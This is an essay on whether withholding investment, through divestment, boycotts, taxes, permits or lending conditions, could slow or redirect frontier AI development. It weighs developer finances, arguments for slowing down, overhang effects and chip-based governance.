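# Can cutting investment in AI slow or redirect its development?

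## How AI development is paid for

Proposals to slow or redirect the development of artificial intelligence by cutting investment range from selling technology shares to blocking data centres. They all assume that the most capable AI systems cost so much to build that whoever controls the money has some control over the systems. Whether that is true depends on where the money comes from, who could withhold it, and how AI companies would respond.

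A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta) that can pay for much of its AI spending with profits from its other businesses. Google is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. A neocloud is a younger company, such as CoreWeave, that borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out their computing power.

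Most of the money spent on AI development goes on capital expenditure, or long-lived assets, mainly data centres, chips and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. These totals are a rough guide to AI spending, since they include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers and leave out neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI computing.

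### From a dollar to a trained model

When a business spends a dollar on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the money often goes through a reseller. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic must also pay to run the model for customers on rented chips. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the company's share prospectus to calculate that this took about 15 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026, and that partner fees and marketing took about another 19. That leaves about 66 cents for salaries, research and new models. A dollar from an investor reaches Anthropic without these deductions.

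Developers soon spend much of the money on computing. They rent capacity from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, or lease the equipment. The data centre's owner has already paid for land, buildings, a power connection and chips from designers such as Nvidia and Broadcom. Developers use some of the capacity to serve customers and some as research compute, the computing power for experiments, automated researchers and training. During training, the chips adjust a model's numerical settings for weeks or months until it performs well enough for customers to pay for it.

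Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Internal use covers the staff's own work with Claude, not all of which is research. The company runs its computing as one pool and does not disclose how the pool is divided, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shortage of money would reduce the computing available to customers or to research.

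Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so withholding investment today would affect the supply next year more than next month. Many of the contracts are also hard to leave. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. But from early 2027, it can end a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice.

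Some investment in AI comes from suppliers and goes back to them as payment for chips and computing. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also placed $26 billion of stock privately with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or computing. Unlike a pension fund, a supplier can win orders from a company it finances, so it may keep investing after a pension fund has withdrawn.

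### Four sources of money

**Customer revenue** can fall quickly. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a decision by one of them would affect revenue more than thousands of cancelled personal subscriptions. However, Anthropic reports more demand than it has the computing capacity to meet, so a departing customer may just free capacity for one who is waiting.

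Governments can also cut off a developer's customers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order was apparently aimed at cyber security rather than finance, but it shows how fast a state can interrupt sales.

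**Profits from other businesses** are the hardest funding source for outsiders to influence, because no investor or lender has to approve their use. Advertising, retail and consumer products help pay for the hyperscalers' AI spending. In October 2026 Google's owner Alphabet reported its slowest advertising growth in five quarters but kept its capital spending plan of up to $205 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). To shrink this source, outsiders would have to tax the profits or persuade people to stop searching, shopping and advertising with these companies.

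**New shares** bring in money that the company never has to repay. In the primary market, a company raises money by selling new shares or borrowing. Anthropic, for example, sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its listing, for about $81 billion. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares or bonds with each other and the company receives nothing, as when one fund sells its Microsoft shares to another. A listing can include both new and existing shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company will receive no proceeds from shares that existing holders sell in the offering.

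Refusing to buy new shares therefore affects the company more directly than selling old ones, but there are many kinds of potential buyers. In Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, lists technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds among OpenAI's backers. The article adds hedge funds, university endowments and pensions. Index funds hardly choose what they buy, because they hold whatever a market index contains. The analytics firm Intropic expected them to account for up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026.

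**Debt** is the source of funding most sensitive to price. A lender gets interest and repayment but no share of the gains if the company does very well, so it worries mainly about default. When that worry grows, the lender asks for more interest. This raises the company's cost of capital, which is the yearly return it must offer investors and lenders to get their money. As the cost of capital rises, fewer projects are worth building. A data centre expected to earn 9% a year is worth building if capital costs 8%, but not if it costs 10%. Analysts measure smaller changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

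A convertible note combines debt and shares: it is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. Anthropic raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google through these notes. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss, which came to $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. This loss used no cash, but it made up most of the $80.7 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the half-year.

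### Who needs outside money

Cash flow is a better guide than profit to which companies depend on investors. A company pays for a data centre upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the years the centre is used. Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta made an operating profit of about $13 billion but had negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion, because it spent $34.9 billion on long-lived assets.

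Microsoft is the clearest case of a hyperscaler funding its investment from its own cash flow. It had $18.6 billion of free cash flow left in the quarter after investing some $45 billion. The others had begun to spend more cash than they generated. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a survey of the quarter's results, reports negative free cash flow of $33.5 billion for Amazon and $9.1 billion for Alphabet. It also cites an S&P Global forecast that the free cash flow of six large AI builders will not recover until around 2029. In 2026, Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion from investors, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta sought up to $95 billion in new shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

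Despite those negative numbers, a hyperscaler would survive without outside money, which it raises to build faster than its profits allow. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter, and its operations covered about $42 billion of that. If every outside investor had refused to fund it, the company could still have built at roughly four-fifths of the pace.

Anthropic comes close to covering its operating costs from sales. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $17 billion in sales and $17.5 billion in costs that quarter, an operating loss of $567 million. The costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company has used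 little of its investors' money, since it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, equipment leases and data centres. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only about $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If investors refused Anthropic money now, its work in 2027 would therefore change little, but it would depend much more on fast sales growth afterwards.

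OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its spending. It forecasts about $35 billion of sales in 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in that year, and another $40 billion more in 2027. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion. Borrowing is expensive for the company because it has no rating from the major credit agencies (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

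OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and held more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). At the forecast rate of cash burn, those funds would last about two years, but not until 2030. Dina cites a company presentation from July that put the total shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. If investors refused to provide more money, OpenAI would therefore be affected, but only after a delay. It would depend less on investors if its revenue triples in 2027, as the company predicts.

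The neoclouds are the least able to fund their own spending. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13–13.3 billion in 2026 and capital expenditure of $37–39 billion, nearly three times as much, and its debt stands near $47 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). In the third quarter the company made $207 million from operations and paid $846 million in net interest. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, has ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, as the definition of cost of capital would predict. But CoreWeave is still building, and has so far turned to other sources of money. CoreWeave (2026) expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months, and its chief executive is looking to these and to hardware partners such as Nvidia for most of its 2027 spending.

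### Ways of reducing the money

People who want to shrink the flow have several instruments, and each belongs to different hands.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment: selling, or refusing to hold, a company's shares or bonds in order to change its conduct | New shares and debt, by raising the cost of capital | Pension funds, endowments, insurers, sovereign wealth funds, private savers |
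| Boycotts | Customer revenue; for hyperscalers, also advertising and retail profits | Businesses, public purchasers, individuals |
| Taxes on profits, chips or computing | Every source, including profits from other businesses | Legislatures |
| Removal of subsidies, such as tax relief for data centres | The cost of building | National, state and local governments |
| Limits on cross-border investment | Foreign money coming in, or domestic money going to developers abroad | National governments |
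| Refusal of building permits | The step from money to data centre | Local councils and planning authorities, under pressure from residents |
| Efforts to deflate publicity, for instance by testing inflated product claims | The expectations that attract investors and customers | Journalists, researchers, financial analysts, campaigners |

The tools available to private individuals mostly act on shares, debt and sales. Taxes can reach the hyperscalers' profits directly, but they require a majority in a legislature. Refusing a permit, unlike the other measures, leaves the company its money, which it may spend in another town. Instead of selling, shareholders can also try engagement, which means keeping their shares and using votes, meetings and resolutions to change a company's conduct.

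### The four links a lever needs

Being able to use an instrument is only the beginning. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a sequence in which finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure conditions capability, and capability makes productivity possible without guaranteeing it. The scheme is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it against data, but it makes plain that money and AI capability are several steps apart. For a financial lever to improve matters, four things have to be true together:

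1. Someone who wants to act is able to.
2. The action moves money, after other investors, lenders and customers have responded.
3. Less money means less AI work, or different work.
4. The result is better than what would have happened anyway.

A pension fund that sells its Microsoft shares probably doesn't reduce Microsoft's spending on AI, because another investor buys the shares and Microsoft pays for its data centres out of its own cash. Lenders who demand better terms from CoreWeave do raise its costs, but it can still build as much if customers and chipmakers fill the funding gap. If CoreWeave did build less, the effect on AI development would depend on who went without the computing power. A developer might drop its free service to protect its training runs, or cut back training to keep the free service. Judging the effect also requires a comparison with the AI work that would otherwise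 have taken place, including work by rivals. A cut that halved one careful developer's research and left a careless competitor untouched could make things worse.

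## The case for cutting the money

People who feared a catastrophe from AI long concentrated on making advanced systems safe, and rarely considered building them more slowly. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged that habit in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace counts several things as slowing down: slower progress in general, as would happen if funding for AI fell; moving people and money from risky projects to other ones; and halting some kinds of work until researchers know it is safe. Grace suggests persuading funders to stop, and moving investment from powerful but poorly understood systems to research that explains them. On whether slowing down is right, Grace considers "probably" a sensible first guess but does not insist on it.

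Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought", against the common objection that nobody can stop a valuable technology. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetically modified food. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, although countries never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Neglect can also delay a technology: Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried seriously to turn it into a drug until 1939.

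These cases show that technologies are sometimes held back even when they could be profitable. But in most of them, the restraint came from regulators or scientists' own ethical rules, so the cases are weak evidence that withdrawing money would work. None of these technologies attracted nearly as much money as the hyperscalers now spend.

Another reply is that a careless rival will build the technology anyway. Grace examines this with a game in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can build AI for one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. Otherwise, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units.

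- If the rival abstains, building returns −1 on average (−1 for the cost, half a chance of losing ten and half a chance of gaining ten), while abstaining returns 0.
- If the rival builds, building returns −6 and abstaining returns −10.

Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and two players who trust each other to abstain have no reason to race. Grace made up the numbers, and if the risk of disaster is low enough, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again. The game suggests that a funding cut should reach all the leading developers, because abstaining alone is the worst position.

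### Five premises

Other writers have added arguments about publicity and politics. The strongest version of the case combines them with Grace's:

1. Slower AI development would turn out better than development at the present speed. The relevant evidence is about who slows down when money is scarce, who catches up, and what happens to safety work.
2. Rapid progress needs rapidly growing investment. Models of computing power and progress test this, as does the record of research after earlier busts.
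3. Investment follows expectations, so it falls when investors stop believing inflated claims. The fall in AI share prices in the autumn of 2026 is the latest test.
4. Savers, customers, critics or governments can remove more money than other sources put back. The evidence comes from divestment and boycotts, from taxes and regulation, and from local opposition to data centres.
5. A less profitable and less popular industry is easier to regulate. The politics of past crashes bear on this.

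Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough for a direct argument. Premise 3 gives people without money a way to take part, and premise 5 gives a reason to make cuts even if they are too small to delay any model.

### Progress bought with investment

Support for premise 2 comes largely from AI developers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the "scaling laws" that the company's founders helped to document, under which AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. The improvement quickly becomes expensive, because each time a developer wants to cut a model's prediction errors by a fixed percentage, it has to multiply the computing power by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, three such cuts take a thousand times the original computing power.

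Investors have so far paid for AI's growth. In 2012 Google bought a three-person company for $44 million, according to *The AI Con* (2025) by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The company had no product, only a paper showing its success with deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, by Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, puts large technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $410 billion in 2025 alone.

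If progress depends on growth like this, it could slow even if spending didn't fall. If budgets stopped rising, the next tenfold increase in computing power would arrive only as fast as chips became cheaper and new data centres added to the old ones. Progress would still continue, because researchers would also keep finding better methods. Bender and Hanna themselves attribute the start of the deep learning boom mostly to cheap microchips and the mass of data on the web, which AI investors had not paid for.

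Even people who favour a global halt have hardly studied funding as a way to control AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such a halt. They mention funding only in passing, as a possible way to discourage research into more efficient training. They add that very little work exists on ways to control AI other than through computing power.

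### Investment and expectations

Investors pay for a data centre years before it earns its money, so they have to rely on forecasts. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that rising share prices and the repayment of data centre investors both depend on claims about what AI software will do. Critics could therefore reduce investment by discrediting those claims, even if they own no shares.

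Bender and Hanna describe hype as exaggeration that makes people feel they must buy or invest early or miss out. They say AI has been hyped from the beginning, when researchers won Cold War military funding with large claims and little evidence. Bender told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the term "artificial intelligence" has itself helped to raise money, first from research funders, then from the US Department of Defense and now from venture capitalists. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies, nearly half of everything they invested.

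The book's stated goal is "to inhibit the next tech bubble", mainly by teaching people to question what they hear. In the interview *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender recommends asking what a system automates and whether its input contains enough information to produce its output. A recording of speech contains enough for a transcript, but a photograph of a face cannot show whether someone is a criminal. Hanna values union contracts that restrict AI at work, but is unsure whether such resistance "pops the AI bubble".

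The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow is more ambitious. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he hopes that better criticism can "attack the bubble frontally". He argues that investors pay much more for shares in a company they expect to grow, because a share is a claim on future profits. Once the company has saturated its market, it needs a new source of growth or its shares will lose most of their value. Executives who own shares would then become poorer, and the company could no longer use its shares to buy other firms.

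AI is supposed to provide that growth. Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), imagines an employer who replaces a worker with AI, keeps half of the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. If investors stopped believing that AI could do the job, they would lose their main reason to fund AI. Doctorow wants this to happen soon, because the bubble has doubled in a year to $1.4 trillion and a larger one will do more damage when it bursts.

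Critics can make the case for cutting investment without showing that AI is useless. Many data centre loans fall due within a few years, as Scherer points out, so lenders could lose money even if AI did transform the economy, but later than they expected.

Criticism has probably not moved much money so far. Investment kept growing after *The AI Con* came out, although it might have grown faster without the critics. Some of the critics' evidence is also out of date. Scherer cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19% while they believed it had sped them up. He also describes all the leading developers as losing billions of dollars a year, but Anthropic now nearly covers its operating costs from sales. Investors can compare a sceptic's claims with results like these, so criticism probably has more effect on investment in products that few customers pay for.

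### Profit and political resistance

A profitable industry can pay for lobbyists and political campaigns, and governments are reluctant to lose the jobs and taxes it provides. If its products are popular, customers will object to restrictions too. Amodei concedes much of this in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), calling AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year, which makes it very difficult to restrain. But Amodei favors limited and carefully targeted rules over making AI less lucrative.

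Savers also have a financial stake in AI. According to Scherer, eight technology companies with large bets on AI make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and more Americans own shares than ever before. Scherer uses these figures to warn about a crash, but they also imply that strict AI rules could cost millions of voters money. Savers with fewer AI shares would therefore have less reason to hope that the rules fail.

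Supporters of this argument think each loss of profit or popularity makes the next rule a little easier to pass, though they don't expect a campaign to make AI unprofitable. They think even a small gain is worth having if everyone's life is at risk. They also expect well-known critics to have more influence than their savings would suggest, because other people notice which companies those critics invest in or promote.

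One saver's sale, however, has a negligible effect on the industry's profits, and even when the stakes are high, selling isn't worthwhile if the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. Unpopularity hasn't been enough to stop the boom either. In a Pew Research survey cited by Salon, only 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad. Grace's examples also weaken premise 5, since governments restrained nuclear energy and cloning while both were still valuable. If governments could do the same with AI, they would not have to wait for it to lose money.

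### An alliance from opposite premises

People who think AI is overrated and people who think it is dangerous both want less money to go into it. Bender, Hanna, Doctorow and Scherer object to harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and to a waste of capital that could end in a crash. Grace, Barnett and Scher worry that the investment will succeed and produce systems that nobody can control.

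The two groups sometimes support the same policy. Scherer notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a moratorium on building data centres, and so does Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose latest book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scherer sees this as an alliance of convenience and regrets it.

The groups can't simply combine their arguments, because they disagree about premise 2. In the interview with Hendrix, Bender ridicules the idea that a large enough model will become smarter than people. If Bender is right, cutting investment prevents waste but no catastrophe. If the scaling laws continue to hold, money buys capability, and investors' high hopes are partly justified. A consistent position between the two is that AI may become very powerful while the companies that build it earn too little, or too late, to repay their lenders.

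They also disagree about what to tell the public. Grace suggests demonstrations of risk, television appearances and science fiction to persuade the world that AI is becoming dangerous. Doctorow considers it "tactically foolish" to treat AI as an extraordinary technology, because developers can use critics' words to raise money. He imagines OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amodei asking investors in the Gulf why they would rebuild a gas terminal when even critics think AI will be godlike. Bender and Hanna likewise argue that worst-case scenarios make developers look powerful. According to net.wars' review, *The AI Con* (2025), they regard prophets of doom and promoters of AI as two sides of the same coin.

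There is little evidence that warnings attract investors. Quartz described Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI as partly a "positioning statement", but that interpretation of the essay doesn't show how investors responded. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers raise more money after prominent warnings. Warnings might also put off some investors who expect them to lead to strict laws.

There is better evidence that worries about AI have drawn people into building it. Grace observes that many people from the AI safety community went on to work on making AI more capable, and that some run organisations that do so. Scherer adds that the billionaire Peter Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute, and considers this a founding event of the movement that made the technology industry obsessed with AI.

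The allies would also want different things after a crash. Doctorow opposes a moratorium on AI and would be content for people to use it as ordinary software, like a plugin for a word processor. People who fear a catastrophe would still have to worry about who bought the bankrupt companies' data centres and whether the new owners used them to train more powerful models.

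## The case against, and the case for conditions instead of cuts

Not everyone who fears AI wants to cut investment in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to kill everyone, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) he argues that partial measures would barely delay it. Stopping one coal power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but on his account, stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives at stake, because everyone would still die slightly later. The delay would be shorter than 5%, since AI researchers work in parallel and the rest would carry on.

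People who are hopeful about AI also object to cuts, because they expect to lose its benefits. Both groups doubt that a cut would reduce AI funding for long.

### Other investors and other buyers

When some investors sell a company's shares, the price may fall, which makes the shares more attractive to everyone else. Suppose investors expect a $100 share to be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%. If worried sellers push the price down to $98, the expected return rises to 12.2%. Other investors then buy, and the price recovers. The company's cost of capital stays higher only if the remaining investors have to hold more of its shares than they want.

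Index funds buy shares even when they aren't a bargain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that these funds had to buy Anthropic's shares soon after its listing, when MSCI added the company to its global indexes.

Developers can replace each other too. Yudkowsky observes that Nvidia sells every chip it can make, so if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its share of the chips. A funding cut could have the same result. If developers want 120 chips and Nvidia can make only 100, developers could cancel 20 orders and Nvidia would still sell every chip. Over several years, though, lower profits could lead chipmakers to build fewer factories, so a long cut would have more effect than a short one.

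A developer with enough customers also needs investors less, and Anthropic nearly has enough. The asset manager Invesco, in *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, expects customers to keep the boom going even if developers deliberately slow their work on new models. Existing models would become cheaper, more people would use them, and demand for computing would continue to grow.

### Lost benefits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the cost of delay in lives. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If AI reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that AI kills everyone. Building it at once then increases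 life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also counts only people alive now, so the calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, replying in *Full speed ahead*, calls it "abhorrent" to argue for acceleration in the present circumstances.

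In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years once developers have a very advanced system that they can test. Investors are unlikely to cut funding at that point. They withdraw when they lose confidence in future profits, which could happen years before AI becomes dangerous.

Cutting investment could also mean less economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think it about as likely as not that AI will automate most work this century and make the economy grow around ten times faster. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares stopping AI to halting technology, because nearly all growth would come from AI. A reader of that piece replied that growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, since people would still adapt it to robots and other uses. Rodriguez (2026), in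 *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, also notes that people could keep using today's models if developers stopped building stronger ones.

These replies are stronger arguments for a halt to the most powerful new models than for a cut in investment. A comment on *The costs of caution* suggests that caution about language models need not delay medical advances that rely on other kinds of AI. A law could draw that distinction, but a shareholder cannot sell only the part of Alphabet that trains frontier models.

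Bostrom lists further ways slowing AI could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries that a restriction does not reach, which is called leakage. A pause could cause a recession, and people who feel poorer might become more hostile to each other. If no catastrophe followed the warnings, the public might ignore later warnings.

### Spending that returns

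A temporary shortage of money may only postpone spending. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and increases this 2.2-fold every year, until investors refuse to pay for any increase for two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2-fold a year.

| Annual spending on computing, $ billion | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
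|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10 | 22 | 48 | 106 | 234 |
| Flat for two years, then back to trend at once | 10 | 10 | 10 | 106 | 234 |
| Flat for two years, then growth at the old rate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 48 |

If spending jumps back to its trend, the cut makes no difference to annual spending from year 3 onwards. The developer then increases spending tenfold in one year instead of three, which leaves researchers and governments less time to learn from the models in between. Critics of a pause call this pent-up potential for rapid progress an overhang. If spending only resumes its old growth rate, the developer stays two years behind for good. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the likely outcome between these two patterns.

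A full return to trend requires three things:

- Investors still have the money and all come back at once.
- Chipmakers, builders and power companies have expanded as if nothing had happened, so there is $106 billion of computing to buy at the old prices.
- The developer can use ten times as much computing without having learned from models of intermediate size.

The supply of computing is probably the biggest obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Earlier growth was easier because the industry had slack that it can use up only once. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, partly because factories could switch from making video game chips to AI chips.

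There is little historical evidence for a full catch-up. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began. Engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft, and when record-setters put them in cars in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI developers are among the main buyers of the chips they use, so chipmakers would notice a cut. Heninger adds that investors might not regain their enthusiasm, and that researchers who had changed careers would return slowly.

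Some people expect a much larger overhang. In a comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reader calculates that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause. Including better algorithms, the effect would be like a training run 4,096 times larger. The calculation assumes that the price of computing falls by three quarters every year and that algorithms improve just as fast while developers cannot train larger models. Most of that progress would also have happened without a pause, so the harm would come from squeezing it into a shorter period.

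*Against “argument from overhang risk”* calls the overhang a second-order effect and doubts that it would outweigh the delay. But even a partial catch-up could do damage. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that powerful AI might arrive later but after a shorter critical period. AI Impacts considers time in that period especially valuable, because researchers would then have more powerful models to study.

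AI Impacts also says that an overhang clearly doesn't arise when computing becomes more expensive. A lasting rise in the cost of capital has much the same effect on a developer, so the overhang argument is weak in that case. It applies better to a short panic, in which funding disappears for a year while chip factories and power stations keep expanding.

### Terms attached to the money

Other people, of whom Dario Amodei is the best known, want to change how developers work without shrinking their budgets. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says "I don't want to stop the reaction, I want to focus it," and imagines accepting economic growth of 9% instead of 10% in return for insurance against AI's risks.

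Amodei made more specific proposals in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Developers would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check their safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on common standards and limits on unchecked progress. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

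Amodei relies on laws and on agreements between developers, but those who fund or insure AI companies could demand similar measures. An investor buying new shares can ask for a board seat or regular safety reports. A lender can require security audits, and early repayment if the borrower fails one. An insurer can refuse to cover a data centre that lacks certain safeguards, though no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Governments can attach conditions to subsidies, loans and contracts.

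Investors and lenders can demand only as much as their money is worth to the company. Suppose one lender offers $10 billion at 8% interest with safety conditions, and another offers the same sum at 8.5% with none. The first loan saves the borrower $50 million a year, so a borrower that cares only about profit will accept the conditions only if meeting them costs less than that. The availability of other funding therefore limits what conditions can achieve, just as it limits cuts. Lenders have the most influence over companies with few alternatives, such as CoreWeave, and the least over hyperscalers. If the law required every lender to impose the conditions, companies could not avoid them by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate.

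A condition is also little use if nobody can check it. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their main risks, and Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Amodei's embedded evaluators could have confirmed the delay.

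Amodei also hopes that competition will spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says this nearly always makes those companies more interested. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic's own race to build superintelligence encourages others to race.

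Competition can also weaken safety practices. Rodriguez points out that a developer that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distrust any plan that needs the agreement of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Investors' conditions need a developer's agreement too, because it can refuse the money.

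### Chips instead of money

Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. His institute, MIRI, has drafted an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence, outlined in its *Summary* (2026). He thinks a ban has to work everywhere, because superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all the others. Investors cannot stop development everywhere by withdrawing from some companies.

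The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let developers keep their chips but restrict how they use them. Its tentative plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests requiring developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that disguised other research as safety work would be giving that research to its competitors. Auditors with extensive access would check how developers used the chips.

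This would nearly reverse Anthropic's current split of computing power, in which paying customers get the smaller share. Developers would keep earning revenue while their research slowed. A funding cut, by contrast, lets each developer choose whether to take computing power from customers or research.

Chips are also easier to count and restrict than money. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons:

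- **Detection:** Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. A transfer of money leaves no such physical trace, and an outsider often can't tell what a company will spend it on.
- **Exclusion:** A government can stop a company from receiving a chip, and the company cannot copy one. If a government blocks one investor's money, another investor's is just as good.
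- **Measurement:** Regulators can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. A billion dollars buys different amounts of computing from year to year, or may go on salaries and advertising.
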